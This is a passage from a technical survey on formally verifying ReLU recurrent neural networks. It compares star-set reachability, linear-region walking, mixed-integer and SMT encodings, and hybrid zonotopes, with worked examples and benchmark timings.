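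### How many pieces there can be

Each stepReLU can at most double the number of stars. Over $T$ steps the memory goes through $Td$ of them, and a readout with $p$ ReLU outputs adds $p$ more. Tran and colleagues conclude in a lemma that the number of stars at step $T$ is, in the worst case, of order

$$2^{Td + p}.$$

Each star stays fairly small by comparison, with at most $T(d + n) + p$ constraints, where $n$ is the largest number of constraints on any single input set. It also gains one coefficient per input number at every step, so with 40 numbers per step and $T = 20$, every linear program has 800 variables.

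The number of inputs can keep the count far below this bound, at least at first. In *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) use a standard result from geometry: a layer of $d$ neurons can cut a space of $n$ input dimensions into at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{d}{k}$$

regions. For $d = 16$ and one number per step, this allows only 17 pieces after the first step instead of 65,536. With 16 or more numbers per step, the formula gives the full 65,536. The limit also loosens as the sequence continues, because each new input adds dimensions to the space.

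### What happened on real networks

Tran and colleagues tested their methods on speaker-recognition networks that Jacoby and colleagues had trained on recordings from the VCTK speech dataset. Each network receives 40 numbers per step and has 20 outputs, one per speaker. Each of the 25 test sequences repeats one 40-number vector at every step. Tran and colleagues checked whether the network still selects the same speaker after $T$ steps if every number at every step can change by up to 0.01.

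They ran the exact method on a small network with one hidden layer. The cost varied greatly from one test sequence to another, as these five show:

| Test sequence | Stars at $T=5$ | $T=10$ | $T=15$ | $T=20$ | Time at $T=20$ | Result at $T=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 s | robust |
| 17 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 36 | 0.47 s | robust |
| 22 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 20 s | not robust |
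| 21 | 2 | 26 | 288 | 3,194 | 162 s | not robust |
| 24 | 3 | 34 | 377 | 4,181 | 378 s | not robust |

Around sequence 3, no ReLU is unstable, so the network is a single affine map there and the analysis takes almost no computation. For sequence 22, the counts are consistent with doubling every two steps. For sequence 24, all four counts are Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step. This growth occurs, for example, when a piece in one mode can continue into either of two modes but a piece in the other mode has only one successor. These counts are far below the worst case, which even for $d = 2$ would allow $2^{40}$ pieces of memory at 20 steps, but the growth for sequences 22 and 24 is still exponential. If sequence 24 kept growing this way, it would produce about 63 million stars at 40 steps.

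At $T = 20$, 20 of the 25 runs finished in under 1.2 seconds, while sequences 21 and 24 took up 87% of the total time. Every robust sequence took less than half a second, and all the slow runs ended in counterexamples. For sequence 24, all 4,181 stars contained a counterexample, so a verifier that followed one star to the end before starting on the next would have had its answer after the first. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues instead computes the complete output set before checking any of it, which is useful for finding every failing input but unnecessary for a yes-or-no question. Stopping early does not always help as much, since at $T = 15$ only one of the 128 stars for sequence 22 contained a counterexample.

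The average time at $T = 20$ was about 25 seconds. Tran and colleagues report that this is roughly 10 times faster than RNSVerify, a tool by Akintunde and colleagues that unrolls the network and solves a mixed-integer program.

These exact results show how the amount of computation grows with $T$, but not with $d$. Tran and colleagues do not give the small network's hidden size, and they report no exact runs on the six larger networks in their study. The small network does not appear to be one of those six. Only 13 sequences are robust on it, whereas at 20 steps the approximate method certifies 23, 25 and 17 of the 25 sequences for the three networks with a single memory layer, which have 2, 4 and 8 neurons in that layer, respectively.

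The six networks have memory layers of up to 8 neurons, and three of them have two such layers. Each readout has 180 ReLUs, arranged in five layers of 32 followed by the 20 outputs. A memory of 8 neurons involves 160 ReLU decisions over 20 steps, so an exact analysis could split more often in the readout than in the memory.

For these networks, Tran and colleagues used the approximate method, which replaces each split with a single larger set. They compared it with RnnVerify, the invariant-inference tool of Jacoby and colleagues, on all 25 sequences and every length from 2 to 20, a total of 2,850 questions. The approximate method proved robustness in 2,463 cases in its most precise setting and in 1,978 in its fastest setting, which skips the linear programs for the ranges. RnnVerify proved robustness in 2,191 cases.

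The abstract states that the approximate method is 100 to 5,000 times faster, but the full results vary more. The fastest setting was between 6 and about 5,000 times faster than RnnVerify, depending on the network and the length. The most precise setting was sometimes much slower. On the network with two layers of 4 memory neurons, it took an average of 509 seconds at 20 steps, while RnnVerify took 2.6 seconds, but it proved 21 cases and RnnVerify proved only 8. Because RnnVerify's certificates for the small network are disputed, some of its successes on the larger networks may also be false.

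### Sparse star sets

Choi and colleagues continued this line of work in *Reachability analysis of recurrent neural networks* (2025). Zhang and Xu credit it with making the star method more scalable by using sparse star sets. Tran, Choi and colleagues describe these sets in *StarV*, a paper on a newer verification tool from the same group. A sparse star omits basis vectors that depend on others and stores only the nonzero entries of its constraint matrix. It can also reduce the number of coefficients according to their depth in the network.

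A sparse format suits recurrent networks because their inputs arrive one step at a time. A constraint that the verifier adds at step 3 can have nonzero coefficients only for the first three inputs. In a run of 20 steps with 40 numbers per input, at least 680 of that constraint's 800 coefficients are zero.

With sparse stars, the tool can also analyze LSTM and GRU networks, two recurrent designs that use smooth gates to control what the memory keeps. These gates are not piecewise affine, so the analysis is approximate. In tests on handwritten digits with $T = 2$, the tool proved the most cases when it solved linear programs and the fewest when it used estimated ranges and the strongest reduction of coefficients.

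These techniques reduce the memory and time needed for each star, but an exact analysis still needs as many stars because the same unstable ReLUs force the same splits.

### Walking from one linear region to the next

Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, find the same pieces in a different order. Their algorithm starts from one input, finds the linear region around it, and moves to neighbouring regions until it has covered the whole input set, rather than pushing a set through the network layer by layer.

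To find a region, the algorithm runs the network on one input and records the activation pattern. With the pattern fixed, every pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so each neuron contributes one inequality. Many of these inequalities are redundant, and a quick bounding-box check removes about 90% of the redundant ones. To test each inequality that is left, the algorithm removes it and uses a linear program to see whether the region grows. If the region doesn't grow, the inequality is redundant. The remaining inequalities define the faces of the region, and each face that is not on the edge of the input set has a neighbouring region behind it.

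When the algorithm crosses a face, it updates the pattern by flipping the neurons whose zero pre-activations define that face. It also goes through the layers in order and recomputes the inequalities of any neuron that received only zeros from the layer before it. Such a neuron has zero pre-activation throughout the old region and contributes no face there, but its pre-activation may become nonzero in the next region if the crossing turns on one of the neurons that feed it.

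In the two-neuron network, the input (3, 1) lies in the region $x_0 \ge 0$, $x_1 \le x_0$, which has two faces. Crossing $x_1 = x_0$ flips both neurons at the second step, and crossing $x_0 = 0$ flips both at the first. The four regions are wedges that meet at the origin, and each has two neighbours, so the walk visits all four and returns to the starting region.

For each region, the algorithm checks whether any input in it leads to a bad output. It works backwards from the bad outputs, which is easier in the inequality format than mapping the region forward because it requires no projection. If the output on the region is $Mx + m$ and the bad outputs satisfy $Ay \le g$, then the bad inputs satisfy $AMx \le g - Am$, whether or not $M$ is invertible.

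The algorithm can stop as soon as it finds a bad input. Vincent and Schwager tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of feedforward networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Two of the networks they tested violate a safety property, and the algorithm found a violation in each within 0.01 seconds. The fastest earlier exact method, which works layer by layer, took 5 to 7 seconds. For two networks that satisfy the property, the algorithm took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the earlier method. Vincent and Schwager argue that layer-by-layer methods must always compute the whole reachable set. That is true of the order these tools usually follow, but a star-based tool could also finish one piece before starting the next.

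The walk needs less memory than a layer-by-layer method because the algorithm can move each finished region to external storage and keep only its pattern in memory, at one bit per neuron. A layer-by-layer method has to keep its intermediate pieces, since later neurons may split them again.

Walking also works on recurrent networks, and Vincent and Schwager's own pendulum example amounts to one. They trained a feedforward network with 12 hidden neurons to predict a damped pendulum's angle and speed 0.1 seconds ahead, and then fed its output back to it 50 times. Let $W_1$ and $b_1$ be the weights and biases of the hidden layer, and $W_2$ and $b_2$ those of the output layer. The hidden neurons then follow

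$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1 W_2\, h_t + W_1 b_2 + b_1\big),$$

which is the update rule of a ReLU recurrent network with $d = 12$ that receives input only at the start.

The algorithm treated the 50 repetitions as one feedforward network with 600 neurons. For starting angles from −90° to 90° and speeds up to 90° per second in either direction, it found 2,781 regions in 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. The reachable set after 50 steps lay inside the starting set, so by induction a state that starts in this set is also in it after every multiple of 50 steps. The result does not cover the steps in between. The backward analysis revealed a flaw in the trained network. Only positive starting angles led to a small target area around the rest position after 50 steps, whereas a real pendulum behaves symmetrically.

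The number of regions is small largely because the pendulum has only two input dimensions. Vincent and Schwager cite a rule of thumb that a network with $N$ neurons and $n$ inputs has on the order of $N^n$ activation patterns, which for this network would be 360,000 instead of the $2^{600}$ conceivable combinations. A recurrent network with a new input at every step is less favorable, because walking through the unrolled network means covering the space of all the inputs together. For the speaker-recognition networks at $T = 20$, that space has 800 dimensions. Vincent and Schwager did not test such a case.

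Both approaches have to visit every linear region in the input set before they can certify a property, so neither avoids the exponential worst case. Drammis and colleagues enumerate the regions of feedforward networks layer by layer, and in their experiments the running time grew linearly with the number of regions. They divide the work among many processors, which is easy because the algorithm can process regions independently. Vincent and Schwager (2025) instead use the connections between neighbouring regions. Their later version of the walk computes regions of attraction (sets of starting states that a system eventually brings to rest at a given point) 15 times faster in their examples.

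## How do SMT and mixed-integer solvers answer the same questions?

A reachability tool computes the states the network can reach and then checks whether any of them violates the property. A solver instead searches directly for a run that violates it. The verifier writes the whole run as one list of constraints: the allowed inputs, the arithmetic of every step, and the negation of the property. The solver then determines whether any values satisfy all of them. If so, the answer is "satisfiable" (SAT), and the values include an input sequence that breaks the property. If not, the answer is "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT), and the property holds for every allowed input.

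For Jacoby and colleagues' toy network with one memory neuron, the verifier would search for five inputs between −3 and 3 that make the output at least 16 at some step. The query is UNSAT because the output cannot exceed 15.

Everything in an unrolled network except the ReLUs is linear. Each ReLU has two cases, and the two kinds of solver differ mainly in how they handle those cases. Mixed-integer solvers represent which case applies with a variable that must be 0 or 1. SMT solvers keep the ReLU as a logical rule and split it into cases only when they have to.

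### One ReLU as four inequalities

Let $z$ be a neuron's pre-activation and $a$ its output, with known bounds $l \le z \le u$, where $l < 0 < u$. Let $\delta$ be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. In both cases $a \ge 0$ and $a \ge z$. We also need $a \le z$ when the neuron is on and $a \le 0$ when it is off.

Each of these last two conditions must apply only in its own case, so we add a term that cancels it in the other. When the neuron is off, $a = 0$ exceeds $z$ by at most $-l$, so adding $-l(1-\delta)$ to the right side of $a \le z$ makes the condition harmless. When the neuron is on, $a$ exceeds 0 by at most $u$, so adding $u\delta$ to the right side of $a \le 0$ does the same. The result is the encoding that *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) and many other works use:

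$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le z - l(1-\delta), \qquad a \le u\,\delta.$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $a = z \ge 0$, and setting $\delta = 0$ forces $a = 0 \ge z$. This is called the big-M encoding, after the large constant $M$ that textbooks use in place of $u$ and $-l$. It uses one binary variable per ReLU, or $dT$ for a memory of $d$ neurons over $T$ steps.

### The two-neuron network as a mixed-integer program

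The network that finds the smaller of two numbers needs four binary variables. Let both inputs range from −1 to 1, and let $(p, q)$ be the memory after the first step and $(r, s)$ the memory after the second. The first pre-activation at the second step is $z = x_1 - p + q$, and the other is $-z$. Since $p$ and $q$ lie between 0 and 1, $z$ lies between −2 and 2.

| Output | Pre-activation | Bounds | Big-M constraints |
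|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $x_0$ | −1 to 1 | $p \ge 0,\; p \ge x_0,\; p \le x_0 + (1-\delta_p),\; p \le \delta_p$ |
| $q$ | $-x_0$ | −1 to 1 | $q \ge 0,\; q \ge -x_0,\; q \le -x_0 + (1-\delta_q),\; q \le \delta_q$ |
| $r$ | $z$ | −2 to 2 | $r \ge 0,\; r \ge z,\; r \le z + 2(1-\delta_r),\; r \le 2\delta_r$ |
| $s$ | $-z$ | −2 to 2 | $s \ge 0,\; s \ge -z,\; s \le -z + 2(1-\delta_s),\; s \le 2\delta_s$ |

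The property is that the first score is higher whenever $x_0$ is the smaller input. Its negation, with a small margin, is "$x_1$ is at least $x_0 + 0.1$, yet the first score does not exceed the second". The scores are $r - s$ and $s - r$, so the query adds two constraints:

$$x_1 \ge x_0 + 0.1, \qquad r \le s.$$

A mixed-integer solver starts by letting the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation is an ordinary linear program, which is easy to solve. One solution here is $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = 0.1$, $p = q = 0$ and $r = s = 0.1$. The solution is false because the last neuron has a pre-activation of −0.1 and should output 0. The relaxation permits 0.1 because $\delta_s$ can be 0.5.

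The solver therefore branches, which means that it solves the problem once with $\delta_s = 0$ and once with $\delta_s = 1$. In both branches a new false solution appears, with $p = 0.1$ although $x_0 = 0$, so the solver also branches on $\delta_p$. Now all four linear programs are infeasible, for the following reasons:

- Either value of $\delta_s$ forces $z \le 0$. If the neuron is on, then $s = -z \ge 0$. If it is off, then $s = 0$, so $r \le s$ makes $r$ zero, and $z \le r$. In both cases $x_1 \le p - q$.
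- Either value of $\delta_p$ forces $p - q \le x_0$. If the neuron is on, then $p = x_0$ and $q \ge 0$. If it is off, then $p = 0$ and $q \ge -x_0$.

Together these give $x_1 \le x_0$, which contradicts the margin. The solver returns UNSAT after seven linear programs, without fixing $\delta_q$ or $\delta_r$. A second query with the inputs' roles swapped covers the case where $x_1$ is smaller.

The margin is necessary because a tie would satisfy $r \le s$. It also means that scaling extends the result beyond the box only to pairs of numbers whose gap is at least a tenth of the larger absolute value.

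This limit matters for trained networks. ARC trained a network of the same shape that gives the wrong answer on about 1 in 13,000 random inputs. According to ARC's analysis, the errors occur when the two numbers differ by less than about one part in 2,000. The query with a margin of 0.1 would also be UNSAT for that network, but with a margin of 0.0001, the query or its mirror image would produce a counterexample.

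### Why tight bounds matter

The big-M constraints are exact for any valid $l$ and $u$, but loose bounds make the relaxation weaker. If $\delta$ can take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the last two inequalities leaves

$$a \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The allowed pairs $(z, a)$ then fill a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, while the true ReLU follows only its two lower sides. For a neuron whose pre-activation is 0, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.5 with bounds of ±1 and up to 50 with bounds of ±100.

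These errors pass from one step to the next. In the query above, the first score actually exceeds the second by at least 0.2, but the relaxation with the bounds in the table allows the second to exceed the first by up to 2.4. If we replace all the bounds with ±100, that figure rises to 149.9. A solver has to branch more to eliminate errors of that size.

Loose bounds can also cause numerical errors. Solvers accept a binary variable as an integer if it is within a small tolerance of 0 or 1, typically about 0.00001. With a bound of $u = 100{,}000$, a neuron that the solver treats as off can therefore still output 1.

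Good bounds can remove binary variables. If $l \ge 0$ the neuron is always on, and if $u \le 0$ it is always off, so neither case needs a $\delta$. Suppose the two-neuron network receives the input (3, 1) and each number can change by less than 1. Then $x_0$ is always positive and $x_1 - x_0$ is always negative. All four ReLUs are stable, and the robustness question becomes a single linear program.

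The quickest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. An example from Hosseini and colleagues shows both its use and its limits. Their network receives two numbers $v$ and $w$ between 0 and 1 at each step and updates one memory value $m$, which starts at zero:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(w - v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v + w) + m\big).$$

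The first inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic therefore allows $m$ to grow by 1 per step, so it cannot prove that $m$ is at most 2 after three steps. It does show that $v + w$ is never negative, so the second inner ReLU can be removed. The inner neurons then add $-2v$ to the old memory if $w \ge v$ and $-(v + w)$ otherwise. Neither expression is ever positive, so $m$ stays at zero forever. A mixed-integer solver can establish this for three steps because its constraints link the two inner neurons through their shared inputs.

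*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) explains that the big-M encoding leaves some slack even with the best bounds, because it treats the pre-activation as one number and ignores how the neuron's separate inputs combine to produce it. A stronger encoding gives each neuron two copies of all its inputs, one for the active case and one for the inactive case. This encoding is as tight as possible for a single neuron, but it makes the program much larger and often performs worse in practice than expected. Other methods group the inputs, or start with big-M and add stronger inequalities only when the current solution violates them.

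### How Reluplex delays the choice

An SMT solver usually has one part that chooses a case for each logical alternative and another that checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* explains that this scales badly for networks because the first part may try every combination of on and off ReLUs, each with a separate linear problem to solve.

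In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues avoid many of these choices by extending the simplex method. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and adjusts the values until all the linear constraints hold. Reluplex stores each ReLU as two variables, the pre-activation and the output, and lets them disagree for a while. It works as follows:

1. Find trial values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLUs.
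2. Look for a ReLU whose output does not match its pre-activation. If there is none, the values are a counterexample.
3. Change one of the two so that they match. If this breaks a linear constraint, use simplex to repair it, and return to step 2.
4. If the same ReLU keeps breaking, split it into its two cases and solve each one separately.

For the query on the two-neuron network, the solver could start with $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = 0.1$ and all four outputs at zero. The linear constraints hold, but $r$ should be 0.1. Raising $r$ breaks the constraint $r \le s$, so simplex raises $s$ to 0.1. But $s$ should be zero because its pre-activation is −0.1, and resetting it breaks $r \le s$ again. The repairs can't succeed because the query has no solution, so the solver eventually has to split.

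Suppose the solver splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is on, then $p = x_0 \ge 0$, so the second neuron is off and $q = 0$. Then $z = x_1 - x_0 \ge 0.1$, so the third neuron is on and the fourth is off. Hence $r \ge 0.1$ and $s = 0$, which contradicts $r \le s$. If the first neuron is off, then $q = -x_0$ and $z$ is again $x_1 - x_0$, so the same contradiction follows. One split is enough because each new fact tightens the bounds on the other neurons.

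Mixed-integer solvers can also tighten bounds after a branch, and would then finish with two cases here as well. Huchette and colleagues describe Reluplex's search as much like a mixed-integer solver's. The main practical difference is that an SMT solver can use rules specific to ReLUs, while a mixed-integer solver benefits from decades of general engineering.

Jacoby and colleagues check their invariants with Marabou, which builds on Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes an optional feature that produces a proof of an UNSAT answer for another program to check. The proof is a tree that branches at each case split. Each leaf gives weights for the constraints so that their weighted sum is a contradiction.

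In the two-neuron example with the first and fourth neurons on, the constraints include $x_1 \ge x_0 + 0.1$, $x_1 \le p - q$, $p = x_0$ and $q \ge 0$. Adding them with equal weights gives $0 \ge 0.1$. A checker only needs to do this addition for every branch and confirm that the branches cover all cases.

Such proofs could help settle disputes like the one over RnnVerify's certificates for the small speaker-recognition network. A checked proof would rule out a mistake inside the solver, but not a mistake in translating the network into constraints. Proof production works with only some of Marabou's features.

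Rounding also causes errors, because both the solver and the network use finite-precision arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a computer program and checks it with rounding included. One of its benchmarks is recurrent, a Hopfield network unrolled for four steps, but it uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU.

### What conflict learning adds

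When a branch fails, the solver can record the conflict that caused the failure. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) defines a conflict as a set of choices that cannot all hold. The solver adds a clause requiring at least one of them to be false, so that it doesn't try the same combination in other branches.

Suppose a solver decides first that the fourth neuron is off and then that the first neuron is on. The deductions above lead to a contradiction without using the choice about the fourth neuron, so the solver can learn the clause "the first neuron is not on". It then tries turning the first neuron off and reaches another contradiction that doesn't depend on the fourth neuron, so it can stop without trying the case in which the fourth neuron is on.

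Short clauses are the most valuable because they rule out the most activation patterns. In a network with $n$ ReLUs, a clause about $c$ of them rules out $2^{n-c}$ patterns (*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, 2023). For $d = 16$ and $T = 10$, there are 160 ReLUs, so a clause about two of them rules out a quarter of the $2^{160}$ patterns.

In 2024, Marabou's developers were still integrating full conflict learning. *PICID* (2025) obtains clauses from Marabou's proofs of unsatisfiability. It traces each failed branch back to the constraints that the proof uses and turns the choices among them into a clause. Each clause comes with its own proof.

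The 2026 paper on incremental verification reuses clauses from one query to the next. This is sound if the second query concerns the same network and allows no inputs or outputs that the first one excluded. It could help an auditor who repeats a robustness check with smaller and smaller disturbances. Increasing $T$ changes the unrolled network, so the condition no longer holds. A clause that follows from the original $T$ steps alone would still be valid, but one that relies on the property at step $T$ might not be.

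No one appears to have published timings for Reluplex or Marabou on an unrolled ReLU recurrent network, so we have to judge from feedforward results. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* compares Marabou with NeuralSAT, a solver with conflict learning. Marabou did better on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which each have 300 neurons and five inputs. NeuralSAT could handle the larger image-recognition networks, but Marabou could not.

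An unrolled network with $d = 16$ and $T = 20$ has 320 memory neurons, about as many as an ACAS Xu network, but it has at least 20 inputs instead of five. Marabou optimizes for small networks partly by dividing the input space into separate problems. Halving every input range creates 32 problems for five inputs and about a million for 20. Marabou's good results on ACAS Xu may therefore not carry over, even to recurrent networks of the same size.

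### RNSVerify and its two ways of unrolling

Akintunde and colleagues published the first solver results for recurrent networks in 2019. Their tool, RNSVerify, uses the mixed-integer solver Gurobi to check an agent that acts on an environment. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on all its observations of the environment so far, and the environment then moves to a new state. The agent is a ReLU recurrent network, and linear constraints describe or approximate the environment.

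To answer a question about step $T$, RNSVerify also needs the agent's action at every earlier step. It adds a separate unrolling of the network for each action, with lengths from 1 to $T$. The "Input on Start" construction carries $d$ numbers for each observation not yet used, while "Input on Demand" carries only the raw observation. In both constructions, the neurons that only carry values must skip the ReLU, which would otherwise turn a stored −1 into 0.

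The test case was a pendulum that the agent should keep upright by pushing it one way or the other. The agent had $d = 16$, and each observation consisted of two numbers, the angle and its rate of change. The pendulum started between 0 and $\pi/64$ to the right of vertical, possibly already falling further to the right. The property was that after $T$ steps it was no more than an angle $\varepsilon$ to the left. The following results are for $\varepsilon = \pi/10$:

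| $T$ | Variables, Input on Start | Time | Variables, Input on Demand | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 0.05 s | 620 | 0.06 s |
| 4 | 2,494 | 2.6 s | 1,590 | 2.2 s |
| 6 | 5,788 | 74 s | 3,008 | 14 s |
| 7 | 8,171 | 54 s | 3,915 | 32 s |
| 8 | 11,130 | 693 s | 4,970 | 0.7 s |

Input on Demand produces smaller problems because it carries two numbers per observation instead of 16. Akintunde and colleagues state that it was faster in all cases, but their figures show a few exceptions, all at two or three steps.

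Solving times can be erratic. In the last row, two encodings of the same question differ in solving time by a factor of about 1,000. The run that took 0.7 seconds was probably fast because the solver found a counterexample early, which ends the search. Proving that no counterexample exists takes longer because the solver has to rule out every branch.

The tool found a real fault for $\varepsilon = \pi/70$ and three steps. It returned a run in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the agent pushes in the same direction at every step, and the pendulum ends 0.046 radians to the left, just past the limit.

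Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the tool scales well with the number of steps, but eight steps is a short test. For both constructions, the number of variables fits a cubic formula in $T$ exactly. The tool adds a longer unrolling at every step, and the layers of each unrolling also carry the observations not yet processed. The search can grow much faster than the number of variables. When Jacoby and colleagues ran RNSVerify on their small speaker-recognition network with $T = 180$, it had not finished after 24 hours.

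### One shared memory

Most of the duplication in RNSVerify is unnecessary, because the agent's memory already summarizes the past. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) therefore encodes the system recursively, using one set of variables for the memory after each step both to choose the action and to compute the next memory. For $d = 16$ and $T = 8$, this requires 8 copies of the memory layer (128 ReLUs), while the separate unrollings of lengths 1 to 8 contain 36 copies (576 ReLUs).

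The method is still sound and complete for a fixed number of steps. It also handles networks with several recurrent layers, and environments where the same action can have more than one result. The paper adds an algorithm for runs with no time limit.

That paper is a short abstract without timings. Hosseini and colleagues published timings in 2025 for RNSVerify, the recursive encoding, and a newer version of their own. The newer version first propagates bounds through time and stops if they are enough to prove the property. Otherwise it uses the bounds to remove every stable ReLU and passes the rest to the mixed-integer solver.

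They tested all three on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land in the wind. The agent had two recurrent layers of 32 neurons each, and the property was that the craft's angle is smaller than $\varepsilon$ after $T$ steps. The limit was 10,000 seconds per question. For $\varepsilon = \pi/30$ the times were:

| $T$ | RNSVerify | Recursive encoding | Recursive encoding with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
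| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 6 | timeout | 93 s | 73 s |
| 8 | timeout | 336 s | 193 s |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392 s | 396 s |

At five steps, the recursive encoding was about 100 times faster than RNSVerify. Adding bounds brought a smaller speedup, which Hosseini and colleagues describe as around an order of magnitude at longer horizons, but at ten steps it was about a factor of four for all three values of $\varepsilon$. Bound propagation alone was enough to answer every question for one and two steps almost instantly. By the fourth step, its bounds were too loose to answer any of them, so the mixed-integer solver was needed.

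With the improvements, verification time still grows with the number of steps, but more slowly. Between one and five steps, RNSVerify's time grew by a factor of about 4.4 per step. Between five and ten steps, the factor was about 1.8 for the recursive encoding and 1.5 with bounds. Hosseini and colleagues also tested groups of two and four agents, each with two recurrent layers of 8 neurons, for up to nine steps, and the time again grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

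These appear to be the most recent solver timings for ReLU recurrent networks. They are hard to compare with the exact star method's timings, because Tran and colleagues tested that method on the small speaker-recognition network, which produces one output at the end and has no environment in the loop. A single unrolling of that network over $T$ steps contains only $T$ copies of the memory layer, so the recursive encoding would have much less duplication to remove and would probably bring a much smaller gain than it did for Lunar Lander.

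## Can one set description hold all the on-off choices at once?

In an exact star method, the number of sets can double at every unstable ReLU. A mixed-integer program avoids listing the sets by using one binary variable per ReLU, but each question needs its own program. Like a star, a hybrid zonotope is a set that a verifier can pass through the network step by step, but its description also includes a binary variable for each on-off choice. Bird, Pangborn and colleagues introduced it in *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) for mixed logical dynamical systems, which record modes with binary variables.

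### Generators that slide and generators that jump

An ordinary zonotope is the set of all points

$$c + \xi_1 g_1 + \dots + \xi_m g_m, \qquad -1 \le \xi_i \le 1.$$

The vectors $g_i$ are its generators and the numbers $\xi_i$ its factors. Two generators in the plane usually give a parallelogram. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre $c$, so none is a triangle. A constrained zonotope also requires the factors to satisfy linear equations, which lets it describe any bounded polyhedron. It closely resembles a star set, whose coefficients satisfy inequalities.

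A hybrid zonotope also has factors that can only be −1 or 1:

$$\{\,c + G^c \xi^c + G^b \xi^b \;:\; A^c \xi^c + A^b \xi^b = r,\;\; \xi^c_i \in [-1, 1],\;\; \xi^b_j \in \{-1, 1\}\,\}$$

The columns of $G^c$ are the continuous generators, and those of $G^b$ are the binary ones. Changing a continuous factor moves the point along a line, while changing a binary factor makes it jump. Fixing all the binary factors leaves a constrained zonotope, so a set with $N$ binary generators is a union of up to $2^N$ polyhedra. Some combinations of binary values contradict the equations and add no points to the set.

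The verifier can apply the basic operations without knowing which on-off combinations are possible. An affine map changes the centre and the generators, and an intersection adds equations.

### The two arms of a ReLU

Plotted against its pre-activation $z$, with $l \le z \le u$ and $l < 0 < u$, a ReLU's output $a$ forms a bent line. A flat arm runs from $(l, 0)$ to the origin, and a sloping arm runs from the origin to $(u, u)$. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, describe both arms with one binary factor $s$ and four continuous factors $p, q, p', q'$:

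$$a = \tfrac{u}{2}(1 - q), \qquad z = a + \tfrac{l}{2}(p + s), \qquad p + p' = 1 - s, \qquad q + q' = 1 + s.$$

We can think of $p$ and $q$ as sliders, one for each arm, and of $s$ as a switch that locks one of them:

- If $s = 1$, the last equation becomes $q + q' = 2$. Neither factor can exceed 1, so $q = 1$ and the output is zero. The slider $p$ is free and moves $z$ from $l$ to 0, along the flat arm.
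- If $s = -1$, the third equation forces $p = 1$, so $z = a$. The slider $q$ is free and moves both from 0 to $u$, along the sloping arm.

The factors $p'$ and $q'$ serve only as slack variables in the equations. A third equation sets $z$ equal to the pre-activation that the network computes. Each ReLU therefore adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three constraints. In *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) get the same counts differently, by intersecting a parallelogram with two shifted copies of itself.

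For $d = 16$ and $T = 10$, the memory layer adds only 640 continuous generators, 160 binary generators and 480 constraints, even if every ReLU is unstable. Zhang and Xu's earlier construction, in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, split the set at each neuron and took the union of the two halves, so the number of generators grew exponentially in the worst case.

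Most combinations of the binary factors are impossible. The following counts come from feedforward networks, some in a control loop. The first three are from Ortiz and colleagues, and the last is from Zhang and colleagues.

| Set | Binary generators | Conceivable combinations | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that approximates $\cos x_1 + \sin x_2$ | 40 | about $10^{12}$ | 829 |
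| Controller for a moving mass | 12 | 4,096 | 32 |
| The same controller and mass over 5 steps, from a small starting set | 60 | about $10^{18}$ | 8 |
| Pendulum network, 5 steps backward from a target | 60 | about $10^{18}$ | 31 |

A star method would need only eight sets for the third row. A hybrid zonotope helps most when many combinations are possible and the verifier doesn't have to list them. Bird and colleagues warn that converting a hybrid zonotope into a list of polyhedra requires an enumeration that grows exponentially with the number of binary factors.

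### Pairing each state with its starting state

Zhang and Xu (2026) apply these sets to recurrent networks in a closed loop, where the output at one step is the input at the next. This is difficult because each layer combines its old memory with its new input, and both depend on the same starting state.

A toy network with one memory neuron shows why this matters. At each step it subtracts its old memory from the current state and applies ReLU. The result is both the new memory and the next state. The starting state $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1, and the memory starts at zero. After one step the memory and $x_2$ both equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, so $x_3$ is always zero. A verifier that stored only the range of each value, 0 to 1, would allow $x_2 = 1$ together with a memory of 0, and would conclude that $x_3$ can reach 1.

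Zhang and Xu keep such values together as follows:

1. Start with a hybrid zonotope that contains every starting state of interest, and set all memories to zero.
2. For each layer, stack its memory from the previous step on top of its current input. The description of the current input already includes all the factors and equations of the older memory, so the two can share them. Each pair in the stacked set then comes from a single run.
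3. Multiply the pair by the layer's weights and add the biases to get the pre-activations. Find bounds for each one, and add a binary generator only if the ReLU is unstable.
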